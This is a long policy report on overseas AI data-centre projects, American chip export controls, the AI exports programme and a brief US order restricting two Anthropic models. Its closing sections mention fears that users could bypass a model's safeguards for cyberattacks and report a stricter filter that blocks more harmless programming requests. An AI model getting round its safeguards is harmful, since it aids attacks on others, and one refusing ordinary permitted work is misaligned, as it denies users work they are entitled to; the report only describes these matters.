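Abu Dhabi's 200-megawatt first phase is small by American standards, however. In September 2026 the research group Epoch AI, in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, put the largest operating AI data centre, Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts, nearly five times as much. The real gap may be wider, because Epoch's figure covers only the computing equipment and Abu Dhabi's may include cooling. The full gigawatt planned in Abu Dhabi would be about as large as Colossus 2 is today, but American sites will probably have grown by the time it is finished.

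### Stargate UK

OpenAI announced the British project with Nvidia and Nscale on 16 September 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UK* (2025) said the project would let the company's models run on computers inside Britain for work "where jurisdiction matters", including critical public services, research, national security, and regulated industries such as finance. A hospital or a bank may face rules against sending some records abroad, so the need is plausible, even if such work is a small part of what people use ChatGPT for.

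Nscale was to supply the capacity at several sites, including Cobalt Park in north-east England. Cobalt Park is inside an AI Growth Zone, an area the government had chosen for data centres. OpenAI was to "explore offtake" of up to 8,000 chips in the first three months of 2026.

Those three months passed without a deal, and on 9 April OpenAI paused the project. It said it would go ahead when "the right conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy" allowed long-term investment, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026) traces the complaint about regulation to Britain's copyright rules for AI. OpenAI gave no date for resuming, and nothing suggests that the project has restarted.

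OpenAI's two reasons for pausing Stargate UK, electricity costs and copyright rules, are believable but incomplete. Industrial electricity in Britain was already expensive when OpenAI announced the project, although costs were rising. Copyright rules mostly affect training, and OpenAI had presented Stargate UK as a place to run finished models. Bloomberg adds that OpenAI was cutting its spending plans before an expected stock-market listing, and a project it hadn't signed for was a natural place to start. Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK* also suggests that wider uncertainties may have contributed.

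OpenAI may not have got far with planning Stargate UK either. It apparently never visited a key site before the announcement, according to a Guardian investigation reported in *OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds* (Stan, 2026). One might expect OpenAI to have visited, since the government presented the project as a major gain for the region, although a tenant can reasonably leave site inspections to its landlord.

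Nscale's other large British project, in Loughton, has also gone badly. Nscale planned to open the site in the last quarter of 2026 with Microsoft as the main tenant, but Euronews' *UK's biggest AI supercomputer may have to wait until 2030s* (2026) reports that it may not have enough power until the 2030s. DCD's *Microsoft pulls out of delayed Nscale data center in Loughton, Essex* reports that Microsoft then withdrew in October. OpenAI had no announced role there, so Loughton's troubles suggest that the difficulty of building in Britain is more than an excuse.

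### Norway and India

OpenAI wanted about half of the Narvik site's 230 megawatts but never agreed terms with Nscale, according to Quartz (2026). Microsoft took the space and agreed in April 2026 to rent more than 30,000 of Nvidia's newer Rubin chips there, which Nscale plans to deliver in 2027 (Nscale, 2026). Microsoft had already committed $6.2 billion to the site, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026).

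OpenAI told ITPro that it would work with Microsoft to get computing capacity in Norway. It may therefore still use the same buildings, but as a Microsoft cloud customer. This gives OpenAI more flexibility because it avoids a long lease, but Norway loses the direct relationship with a lab that the Stargate plan had offered. It isn't clear whether Nscale still intends to give Norwegian start-ups and researchers the priority access that OpenAI announced.

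Construction at Narvik has continued without OpenAI. *Signerte kontrakt for utvidelse av datasenteret i Narvik* (Fenstad, 2026) reports that the contractor Hent is constructing three buildings totalling 100 megawatts and expects to finish in 2027. The original target was 100,000 chips by the end of 2026, so the project is late and, for now, smaller than planned, but it has a paying tenant. Narvik's cheap hydropower and cool climate presumably helped Nscale find a replacement quickly, whereas nobody has publicly taken OpenAI's place in north-east England.

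In India, OpenAI would again rent from a local company. It said in February 2026 that it would be the first customer of the data-centre business of Tata Consultancy Services, a large Indian technology company. The plan starts at 100 megawatts and could grow to 1 gigawatt. The first stage would power about 46,000 chips if it ran as many per megawatt as Loughton.

### Comparable projects

Anthropic also rents from Nscale, on a much larger scale, but in the United States. Its contract is worth about $45 billion over six years and covers roughly 460 megawatts in West Virginia, according to Teknisk Ukeblad (2026), citing Bloomberg. The deal shows that a lab will sign a very large lease when the site suits it, and that European developers can find their biggest customers in America, though it gives no foreign government a data centre.

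Mistral owns its site near Paris and borrowed money to build it. It can't withdraw from the project as OpenAI did in Britain, because it would still have to repay the debt.

In Saudi Arabia, the state is leading. Humain, which is backed by the kingdom's Public Investment Fund, plans more than 6 gigawatts of data-centre capacity and says it is on schedule despite the war, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026). It wants to raise an initial $2.5 billion from investors. At Abu Dhabi's cost per megawatt, 6 gigawatts would require about $180 billion, so this first round would cover between 1% and 2% of the total.

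The table compares the plans with what is in service. "None reported" means that the source describes no working capacity at the site.

| Site | Announced | Operating | Position in late 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abu Dhabi, Stargate UAE | 1 gigawatt, with 200 megawatts due in 2026 | None reported | Buildings for 200 megawatts finished, commissioning under way | Telecompaper |
| Rest of the Abu Dhabi campus | 4 gigawatts | None reported | UAE reviewing the design | The Straits Times |
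| Britain, Stargate UK | 8,000 chips, perhaps 31,000 later | None reported | Paused by OpenAI in April | Bloomberg |
| Loughton, Britain | 50 megawatts, rising to 90 | None reported | Delayed; Microsoft has withdrawn | DCD |
| Narvik, Norway | 230 megawatts, perhaps 290 more later | None reported | 100 megawatts under construction for 2027 | Fenstad |
| Glomfjord, Norway | 60 megawatts | 30 megawatts | Running in prefabricated units | Computer Weekly |
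| Saudi Arabia, Humain | More than 6 gigawatts | None reported | Raising money | Al-Eqtisadiah |

Glomfjord, the only site here with working capacity, is a small Nscale project that was never part of Stargate. Nscale opened it with prefabricated units, which a manufacturer can deliver in months. A conventional building takes two to three years, according to Computer Weekly. At that pace, a project announced in mid-2025 would open between mid-2027 and mid-2028, so the 2026 targets for Abu Dhabi and Narvik were ambitious, and a site that is still unfinished has not necessarily failed.

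### Why projects slip

*Electricity.* Developers need both affordable power and a grid connection, and a country can have one without the other. Norway's hydropower is cheap, but Nscale is still in the queue at Statnett, the national grid operator, to connect several large sites, including a one-gigawatt application in the Helgeland region. In Britain, OpenAI complained about the price of power, and Loughton lacks a grid connection. A government could, for example, move data centres up the queue or subsidise their power, but other users would then wait longer or pay more.

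Nscale, the developer in both Britain and Norway, has stretched finances. It lost $1.02 billion in the first half of 2026 on revenue of $140.6 million, according to Rijo. Its direct costs before depreciation were $189.6 million, so it spent more on providing its service than it earned from it. Heavy losses are normal for a company that builds before its income arrives, and customers have signed commitments worth $103.4 billion. However, nobody has yet committed to finance the construction for Anthropic's contracts, which are worth up to $44.6 billion.

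Nscale also has $5.5 billion of debt. *Nscale's IPO filing shows $5.5bn of debt* (Dina, 2026) quotes what the company told investors in a filing: "We will require additional capital to fund our business." If lenders became nervous about AI, Nscale might have to choose which sites to finish, and it would probably favour those with firm contracts. A government relying on such a developer should therefore ask who has signed the lease as well as which lab's name is on the project.

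Iran's attacks have made building in the Gulf more expensive because of the added air defences, blast-resistant concrete and backup systems. They also threaten service after a site opens. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September, six months after the March attacks. A ministry that relies on a single local data centre would need a second site, and putting it abroad would conflict with the wish to keep its data at home.

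The first phase in Abu Dhabi continued despite the Gulf war, where a state-backed developer had the money and a political reason to keep going. OpenAI paused its project in peaceful north-east England before it had agreed to rent any chips. Two projects are too few to prove much, and Abu Dhabi's was far more valuable to everyone involved. But they suggest that a firm promise to pay matters more to whether a data centre opens than the safety of its location.

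## How does American export policy decide which deals go ahead?

American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of the chips that run frontier models, so Washington can stop or shrink a foreign data-centre project by refusing an export licence. It cannot use chip licences to block a deal like Chile's, which covers software and training. Licensing also does not seem to have caused the troubles of OpenAI's British and Norwegian projects, because close allies can generally buy the chips without a licence. The controls matter most in the Gulf and South-East Asia, where Washington rewrote the rules in July and November 2026.

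The US government also promotes AI exports, and in November it offered foreign buyers 33 packages of American technology. Being included can help a deal go ahead, but it doesn't replace an export licence.

### What the chip controls cover

BIS controls AI chips above a set level of performance, the servers that contain them, and related software and technical know-how. The controls still apply after the first sale, so a company in Dubai may need new American permission to resell a server abroad or transfer it to another firm in Dubai. They also cover chips made outside the United States with American technology. Without that provision, they would not cover most of Nvidia's products, which are made in Taiwan.

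An exporter has to check where the chips are going, who will use them and what for. Some shipments need no licence, and others qualify for a licence exception, which is a standing permission with conditions. For the rest, the exporter applies to BIS, which consults other departments and can approve the sale, refuse it or attach conditions.

Senior officials make the largest decisions. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the November rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. In Qatar's case, the Commerce Department has already agreed to authorise the exports, so the officials who handle each application will mostly check that it fits the deal.

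### From country tiers to separate deals

The current controls date from October 2022, when BIS set out to stop Chinese companies from getting the compute needed for frontier models. BIS expanded the controls in 2023. Exports to the Gulf were harder to decide because the buyers were American partners who also did business with China. CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* recounts that the Biden administration supported a partnership between Microsoft and G42 in 2024. The administration set strict security terms, and G42 had to cut ties with Chinese technology firms and engineers, according to CEPA's *Mideast AI Bonanza Risks Undercutting US Chip Controls*.

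In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which covered chip exports worldwide. According to a commentary in the Washington Examiner, the rule sorted countries into three tiers. Close allies could import chips without limit, embargoed countries could import none, and everyone else had a quota. Israel and the Gulf monarchies were among the countries with quotas. CEPA notes that the rule also restricted sales to Estonia and Poland, both NATO members.

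A government could at least look up its position under the tiers. But industry and several allies protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. The replacement took 18 months. Meanwhile, companies were unsure which parts of the old rule still applied, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

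One argument during those months was about Chinese-owned companies outside China. On 31 May 2026 BIS confirmed that a sale to any company with a Chinese ultimate parent needs a licence, wherever that company is based. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that an 18-month gap in enforcement may have let such companies buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licences. Trump officials deny that the gap existed.

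With no general rule in force, the administration negotiated country by country. In 2025 it authorised the UAE and Saudi Arabia to buy up to 35,000 chips each, according to Wilkins's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips* (2026).

### The rule in force in December 2026

BIS filed the replacement on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. It is an "interim final rule", which applies before the public has commented on it. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, so it may still change the details.

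The rule restores licence requirements for three groups of countries that concern Washington for reasons such as missile technology or an arms embargo. Qatar and Saudi Arabia are in the missile group. The rule also adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick considers these five a "higher-than-normal risk" for chips ending up elsewhere, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026).

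Companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt in those five countries if the exporter files reports. A Singaporean data-centre developer that wants to host a lab's models therefore needs a licence for its chips, while an American cloud company building there does not. This gives labs a reason to rent from American companies abroad and makes locally owned data centres slower to equip.

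The larger change is to the rules on renting chips. BIS wrote in 2009 and 2014 that selling computing power over the internet was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. So a Chinese company that couldn't buy an advanced chip could rent one in another country. Exporters now need a licence if they know a data centre will supply a "significant" amount of computing power to companies from China, Macau or any other country under a US arms embargo. A company counts as being from one of these countries if its headquarters or ultimate parent is there.

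BIS sets the limit at 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, an older but still common chip, performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second.

- 1,979 × 8 = about 15,800 TPP per H100
- 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = about 760 H100s

Suppose a start-up in Kuala Lumpur has a parent company in Shenzhen and wants to rent 1,000 H100s from a data centre with no other Chinese-owned customers. Those chips total 15.8 million TPP, so the data centre needs a licence for them. If the start-up rents 700, the total is about 11 million and the new control doesn't apply. Newer chips are faster, so it takes fewer of them to reach the limit.

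Splitting the order between two sites doesn't help if the operator has networked them to work as one, because the rule adds linked data centres together. The start-up might still rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators. Training one large model that way would be slow and awkward, but running finished models would be easier.

The control also applies if a data centre takes on such customers after its chips arrive. Data centres that already serve them have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers. Under it, governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or a lower status in the export-control system.

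The rule also tightens the checks on factories that make advanced chips for foreign designers and formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule. The repeal removes the export classification that BIS had created for model weights.

### Qatar's 300,000 chips

Four days after the new rule took effect, Qatar received permission under it to buy up to 300,000 chips, though it may buy fewer. The U.S. Department of Commerce values the exports at tens of billions of dollars. If Qatar uses the full allowance, American companies will operate two-thirds of the chips and QAI the remaining third.

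To use the whole allowance by the end of 2028, Qatar would have to import about 12,000 chips a month. At the 2.17 kilowatts per chip planned for Loughton, the full allowance would need about 650 megawatts. The earlier estimate of nearly a gigawatt was based on Mistral's higher rate. A conventional data centre that Qatar started now would probably open between late 2028 and late 2029, so Qatar will need to use sites already under way, install prefabricated units, or store chips until a site is ready.

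The deal comes with conditions, which the department names but does not describe in detail. Physical access controls determine who can enter the building and touch the machines, and should make it harder to remove chips or copy the weights stored on them. Remote access controls cover people who log in from elsewhere. Customer-identity checks, which banks and regulators call "know your customer" or KYC, are meant to establish which company is renting the chips and who owns it.

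BIS says it will monitor compliance on an ongoing basis. It can count the chips to confirm that they are in Qatar, but finding out who uses them is much harder. A customer may hide its owner behind several companies, and the operator has a reason not to look closely because it wants the business. How well the monitoring works will depend partly on whether BIS can see QAI's customer records itself or has to rely on QAI's summaries.

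The department also mentions Qatar's economic partnership with the United States, which is worth at least $1.2 trillion and includes direct investment, and an American trade surplus of $2.4 billion. Neither affects whether the chips will be secure. Their inclusion suggests that the licences are part of a wider bargain, in which a country with less money to invest would be in a weaker bargaining position.

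### How the UAE and Saudi Arabia compare

Qatar's allowance is more than eight times what the UAE and Saudi Arabia each received in 2025, but the UAE has had better terms since July 2026, when BIS moved it out of two restricted groups and into Country Group A:5, which otherwise consists of NATO members and other allies. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) explains that the new rule also names parties that can receive certain advanced chips and servers without a licence.

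The Emirati government, G42 and its subsidiary Core42 qualify, as do American companies operating in the UAE, such as Amazon, Apple and xAI, according to *US makes it easier to export certain military items* (Gulf Times, 2026). *UAE gets easier access to US AI chips* (Varghese, 2026) also names OpenAI, Microsoft and Oracle.

The first phase of Stargate UAE has room for roughly 92,000 chips. An allowance of 35,000 would have filled less than two-fifths of it, unless American partners had obtained their own licences. The main companies involved no longer need approval for each shipment.

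No other Middle Eastern state has this status, according to Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (2026). The UAE is also the only country in its new group that belongs to none of the international export-control regimes, through which governments agree on what to restrict. BIS has tried to compensate by vetting individual companies in the UAE, whereas for most other members of the group it trusts the whole country, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE*. This seems reasonable for chips, since the risk depends mostly on who runs the data centre.

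The Emirati state-backed investor MGX still has to apply for licences, but BIS has promised to "favorably review" applications that involve it. MGX had earlier used a digital currency from a company affiliated with President Trump's family to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren attacked the BIS decision and called for Lutnick to testify. The timing doesn't prove that the investment bought the favourable treatment, but negotiating with countries and companies one at a time invites that suspicion more than published tiers would have.

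Saudi Arabia has neither Qatar's numbers nor the UAE's status. The 35,000 chips approved for Humain would use about 76 megawatts at the Loughton rate. Humain plans more than 6 gigawatts, which would require about 2.8 million chips. Unless Washington has approved more since 2025, Humain has permission for little more than 1% of the chips it needs.

| | Qatar | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|---|
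| Chips authorised in 2025 | – | Up to 35,000 | Up to 35,000 |
| Later terms | Up to 300,000 through 2028 | No individual licence for approved parties | Not in the UAE's group |
| Recipients | QAI (up to 100,000); US-operated sites (up to 200,000) | Government, G42, Core42, named US companies | – |
| Safeguards | Access rules, customer checks, BIS monitoring | US vetting of each approved party | – |
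| Source | U.S. Department of Commerce | Wilkins; Gulf Times; Squire Patton Boggs | Wilkins; Gulf Times |

Commerce says its earlier deals in the region also had rigorous security requirements, so the blanks for Saudi Arabia don't mean that its chips came without conditions.

### The American SI Exports Program

Exporters need buyers as well as licences. The American SI Exports Program, which President Trump created with Executive Order 14320, is meant to help find those buyers. The Commerce Department's International Trade Administration runs it, so one part of Commerce now promotes exports that another part, BIS, may have to refuse.

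Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026) describes delays and some confusion before the U.S. Department of Commerce opened the programme to proposals on 1 April 2026. Consortia of companies had until 30 June to apply. According to the department's *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals* (2026), each package had to cover the full stack, from AI hardware and data-labelling systems to applications for particular industries.

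The programme's stack does not include electricity, although lack of power has delayed several projects that already had a developer and a lab. A government can therefore buy a "full-stack" package and still lack the electricity to run it.

The American AI Exports Program excludes Chinese companies and technologies, according to Simpson Thacher's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026). Each consortium had to name a target country or region, identify its foreign competitors there and explain how a sale would serve American interests. A proposal is stronger if the buyer is choosing between American technology and a rival from a "country of concern", and American help could sway the choice, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *Commerce Calls for Proposals for American AI Exports Program*. The departments of State, War and Energy and the White House science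 office help evaluate proposals.

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026) counted 78 applications. The department had aimed to check each one within 14 business days and decide within another 60 days, or by about 20 September, but it named the first 33 consortia on 16 November. More may follow, since unsuccessful applicants can revise and resubmit their proposals.

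Salesforce, an American business-software company, leads one of the 33 groups. Its package runs on Salesforce's own cloud system, uses its subsidiary Informatica to manage data, and offers AI agents built on models from Salesforce and other companies, according to Stan (2026), in *Salesforce is among 33 groups the US picked to export ‘Super Intelligence’*. A frontier lab could take part in a package like this by supplying a model, without leading a bid or building a data centre.

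Just before the announcement, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI and Anthropic might be among the companies named, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Administration Plans to Name Nvidia* (2026). A day later, OpenAI announced its memorandum with Chile and credited the programme's support.

American diplomats will present the packages to foreign governments as a "menu". Consortia on the menu may also get priority in talks between governments, referrals for federal loans and other finance, and faster export-control reviews. The official wording on reviews offers only "priority consideration for transaction-specific export control engagement", which sounds like an earlier meeting with officials and does not guarantee approval.

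A second phase opened for applications on 30 November. Companies can now form a consortium around one deal and offer only the layers that the buyer needs. For example, a ministry that wants a chatbot for its schools does not need a data-labelling system. The second phase should suit labs better, because few of their country agreements cover a full stack.

### Pax Silica

The State Department also leads Pax Silica, a group of countries, including the UAE, that cooperate on the AI supply chain, from minerals to chips and data centres. In June 2026, Washington announced initiatives to expand the group's AI work, according to *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (Combs, 2026). Members may find it easier to negotiate over chips, but BIS still issues the licences.

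### Do chip sales keep countries on American technology?

The case for selling relies on how hard it is to switch suppliers. A country whose engineers know Nvidia's software and whose ministries use American models will probably keep buying both. Supporters also argue that if the United States refuses to sell, the country will buy from China. Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, said the programme would cement America's position as "the indispensable engine of secure, cutting-edge AI".

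The UAE is the best evidence for this argument. It made concessions on China in both the Microsoft partnership and the Stargate deal, so it clearly valued American chips highly.

Buyers may not be able to turn to China instead. Chinese developers sell models abroad, but China has far less compute than the United States, and its companies have been renting American chips in other countries, which suggests it has few advanced chips to spare, at least for now. Washington can probably insist on strict terms, because a Gulf state has nowhere else to get hundreds of thousands of top chips soon.

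The United States also gives up some of that bargaining power when it removes the licence requirement. Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, argue that it is unclear what the United States got in return for easing the controls on the UAE. The official reasons do mostly concern the past, including Emirati help against Iran, investment that the UAE has already made and the two countries' long military partnership. BIS could reverse the change, but by then American companies would have billions of dollars of equipment in Abu Dhabi and would presumably object.

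### Will the chips or the computing power reach China?

Critics mainly fear diversion, in which chips sold to an approved country end up serving somebody else. A buyer might ship the chips on to China, a Chinese company might buy them through a foreign subsidiary, or a Chinese customer might rent them where they are. Earlier administrations held back from large sales to the Gulf partly because of this fear.

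Megaspeed is the most prominent recent case. Johnson describes it as a Chinese company and cites reports of $12 billion in chip deals with Nvidia, some of whose chips may have been sent to China. Nobody has publicly established where the chips went. Even so, it is troubling that officials can't readily account for purchases comparable in size to a national programme's.

Renting was a much more open route. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on the CCP, said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that China had been exploiting such loopholes "for years". But for 17 years BIS's published view was that renting out computing power was not an export, and Morrison Foerster calls the new rule's statements about the legality of past rental arrangements "contestable". Chinese companies' use of rented chips therefore shows that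 they wanted American computing power and could get it, but not that data centres were breaking the law.

Both problems arise mainly outside the Gulf. The five countries that Commerce singled out for diversion risk are in South-East Asia and South America. A huge campus with American companies on site is also easier to inspect than a chain of small resellers. In the Gulf, the greater risk is probably a customer that hides its Chinese ownership. The new rule and the Qatar deal both address this by requiring checks on customers.

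BIS has to enforce those checks, and in 2025, when the first Gulf deals were under discussion, CEPA described the agency as "understaffed, underfunded, and poorly equipped". Since then BIS has taken on monitoring in Qatar, vetting in the UAE, licences for five more countries and a worldwide rule on remote access. The White House said in 2025 that the UAE had committed to "stringent measures" against diversion, but according to The Cipher Brief, a group of Senate Democrats wrote to Lutnick and Secretary of State Marco Rubio asking for more scrutiny. Their request was reasonable, because outsiders can't judge the measures without seeing inspection results.

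A thief who copied a frontier model's weights could run the model anywhere. Hosting the model in more countries raises the risk of theft because it creates more copies and involves more staff. Physical-access rules help, but they would do little against an insider with a valid pass. No theft from a Gulf site is known, so this risk is hypothetical. But the potential loss is large and a lab might not notice a copy for some time, so it would be unwise to wait for proof.

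Chip exports move computing power offshore. While chips are scarce, each one sent to Doha is one fewer for American data centres, and a host government under pressure could seize a site or cut its power. Qatar's 650 megawatts would be about two-thirds of what Colossus 2, the largest American site, draws for its computers alone. That is a lot for one small country but little beside the American total, which is still growing. The multi-gigawatt plans in Abu Dhabi and Saudi Arabia would matter far more if they are built.

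The Qatar deal only partly addresses this concern. American companies will operate most of the chips, so they can choose the customers and switch the machines off remotely. But having an American operator doesn't protect a data centre from a nearby war, as Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centres showed.

### What should the export programme promote?

The arguments over promotion are milder, because most participants want the programme to exist. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, warns against requiring every exporter to go through it. Formally, companies can still sell without joining, and the U.S. Department of Commerce describes the programme as an addition to its existing export services. However, BIS has limited staff, so giving 33 consortia quicker attention could make other exporters wait longer, which would most affect small companies with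 good products but no partners.

The Institute for Progress, another think tank, is more concerned with which packages and countries should come first. The programme's criteria partly address this by favouring markets where American help could beat a Chinese offer. But each consortium chose its own target markets, and companies prefer buyers who can pay. A poorer country considering a cheap Chinese system may attract no bids, even though American support could make more difference there than in a rich Gulf state, which will attract bids without help.

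The America First Policy Institute, which is close to the Trump administration, wants more funding and stronger security. The programme mostly refers companies to federal lenders. That may be enough for Salesforce, but a government that can't afford a data centre needs a loan or a subsidy more than a list of packages. Security is one of the criteria for selecting packages, so the department could use them to demand more, for example by requiring independent tests before it renews a consortium's status.

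Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) raise a more basic objection in *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*. They worry that the programme will just approve deals that companies would pursue anyway, and want the government to treat it as economic statecraft. It is hard to see what official support changed in Chile's case. The memorandum involves no chips and no money, and OpenAI had already signed similar agreements with other governments, some of them before the programme had chosen any consortium. The phase that opened on 30 November makes the problem worse, because a company can now apply after it has found its customer.

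## What happens when Washington restricts the model itself?

Washington can stop a foreign data centre from opening by refusing a chip licence, but that doesn't cut off a ministry that already uses an American model over the internet. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted such users too, by barring foreign nationals from two new Anthropic models. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off worldwide. The department withdrew the order after 18 days but kept the option of imposing it again. Lawyers still disagree about whether the department had the power to issue it.

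### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to members of Project Glasswing, a small group of organisations that use Anthropic's models to defend computer systems.

On the evening of Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model and risked civil and criminal penalties if it disobeyed, according to NewsTimes' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Officials worried that people could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and use the model in cyberattacks.

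The order covered foreigners everywhere, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its older models kept working.

Commerce restored access in stages. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which let what he called "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 without a licence (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*). Fable 5 remained restricted until Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June.

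| Who lost access | Model | When it came back | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public and businesses, in every country | Fable 5 | From 1 July, with no fixed date for customers of the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds | Anthropic |
| Approved US organisations | Mythos 5 | After US approval on 26 June | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's foreign employees | Mythos 5 | Commerce dropped the licence requirement on 26 June | Reddie |
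| Foreign members of Project Glasswing | Mythos 5 | Still under discussion on 30 June | Anthropic |

On 1 July Anthropic announced that access to both models was back, but didn't say whether this included every foreign member of Glasswing. American organisations therefore got Mythos 5 back at least four days before foreign ones.

The effects on particular customers are poorly documented. The clearest case is Legion LegalTech, an American legal-software company that used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada. It sued the US government on 23 June and asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, according to The Next Web (2026). The order also covered officials of allied governments, including staff at Britain's AI Security Institute, who had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release. But public accounts don't identify a government that lost a service it relied on.

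This may be because Fable 5 had been available for only three days. Few organisations could have built much around it, and those that had could usually go back to an older model. An order against a model that a ministry had used for a year would do far more damage.

### How using a model could count as an export

Under American law, a company can export technology without sending it abroad. If it releases controlled technology or source code (the human-readable instructions that make up a program) to a foreign person inside the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country. Lawyers call this a *deemed export*. For example, if an Indian engineer on a work visa reads her employer's controlled source code in San Francisco, that counts as an export to India. A permanent resident of the United States doesn't count as foreign.

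A model's weights fit this law fairly well, because anyone who has them and enough compute can run the model. But when somebody in Paris asks Fable 5 a question, the weights stay on Anthropic's servers and only the answer is sent abroad. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) points out that a control on the weights alone would miss ordinary users and mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom might be needed to fix the safeguards. To reach the user in Paris, Commerce has to treat either the use of the model or the answer as the export.

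The first theory conflicts with the old BIS opinions that left rented chips uncontrolled. Those opinions also exempt software that customers use over the internet without receiving technology or source code, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology doesn't count as a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology.

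Commerce could reply that a model's answers do reveal something, because a rival lab can ask the model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese labs of doing this, which is called distillation. However, Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares a model's answers to compiled software, the form of a program that a computer runs. The deemed-export rule exempts compiled software even though an expert can laboriously work back from it to the source code. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation probably doesn't make a chatbot's answers a release.

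The second theory is stronger. Export law defines technology to include information needed to develop or use a controlled item, so detailed help with a cyberattack might qualify. But most answers, like a summary of a rental contract, wouldn't. This theory could justify blocking dangerous answers, and might justify blocking the whole model if its filters didn't work. Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether the filters worked.

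### The authority that Commerce used

Lutnick's first letter was an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence to export something it could previously export without one. Commerce has often sent such letters to stop chip companies from selling to particular Chinese customers, and has sometimes followed them with a general rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) finds this type of letter familiar but the breadth of Lutnick's unprecedented, because it applied to every foreigner in the world.

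Lutnick cited two legal provisions. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in a short list of countries, including China and Russia.

The second provision is a strange basis for barring a Canadian lawyer or a Danish nurse from using the models. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities give BIS grounds to worry about foreign military intelligence, but knows of no precedent for using that worry to justify a worldwide licence requirement. The first provision is probably the better fit because it isn't tied to particular countries. Neither provision establishes whether using a model is an export.

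Congress hasn't settled it either. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to the use of American technology over the internet. Critics of the June order reasonably ask why the House would pass this bill if Commerce already had the power, though legislators sometimes put into law a power that an agency believes it has. In November BIS moved away from its old opinions on rented chips, which suggests it would defend a broad reading in court. Legion's lawsuit might have tested the question, but Commerce withdrew the order a week after the company sued, which may have left the judge with little to decide.

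### What Anthropic promised in return

According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Lutnick's letter of 30 June listed Anthropic's commitments to look for and address security risks, work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and report malicious activity.

Anthropic was more specific in its own announcement, saying it will give government testers earlier access to any model that advances abilities relevant to national security, and to that model's safeguards. Its technical staff will work beside the testers. It will also quickly tell officials about serious ways to bypass its safeguards, set aside compute for government research, and help write a voluntary industry standard. The effects of the June order will therefore last much longer than the suspension did.

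Anthropic added a stricter filter to Fable 5, which it admits will block more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The filter also affects users abroad, including foreign governments that buy access to the model, even though those governments had no part in the talks that produced it.

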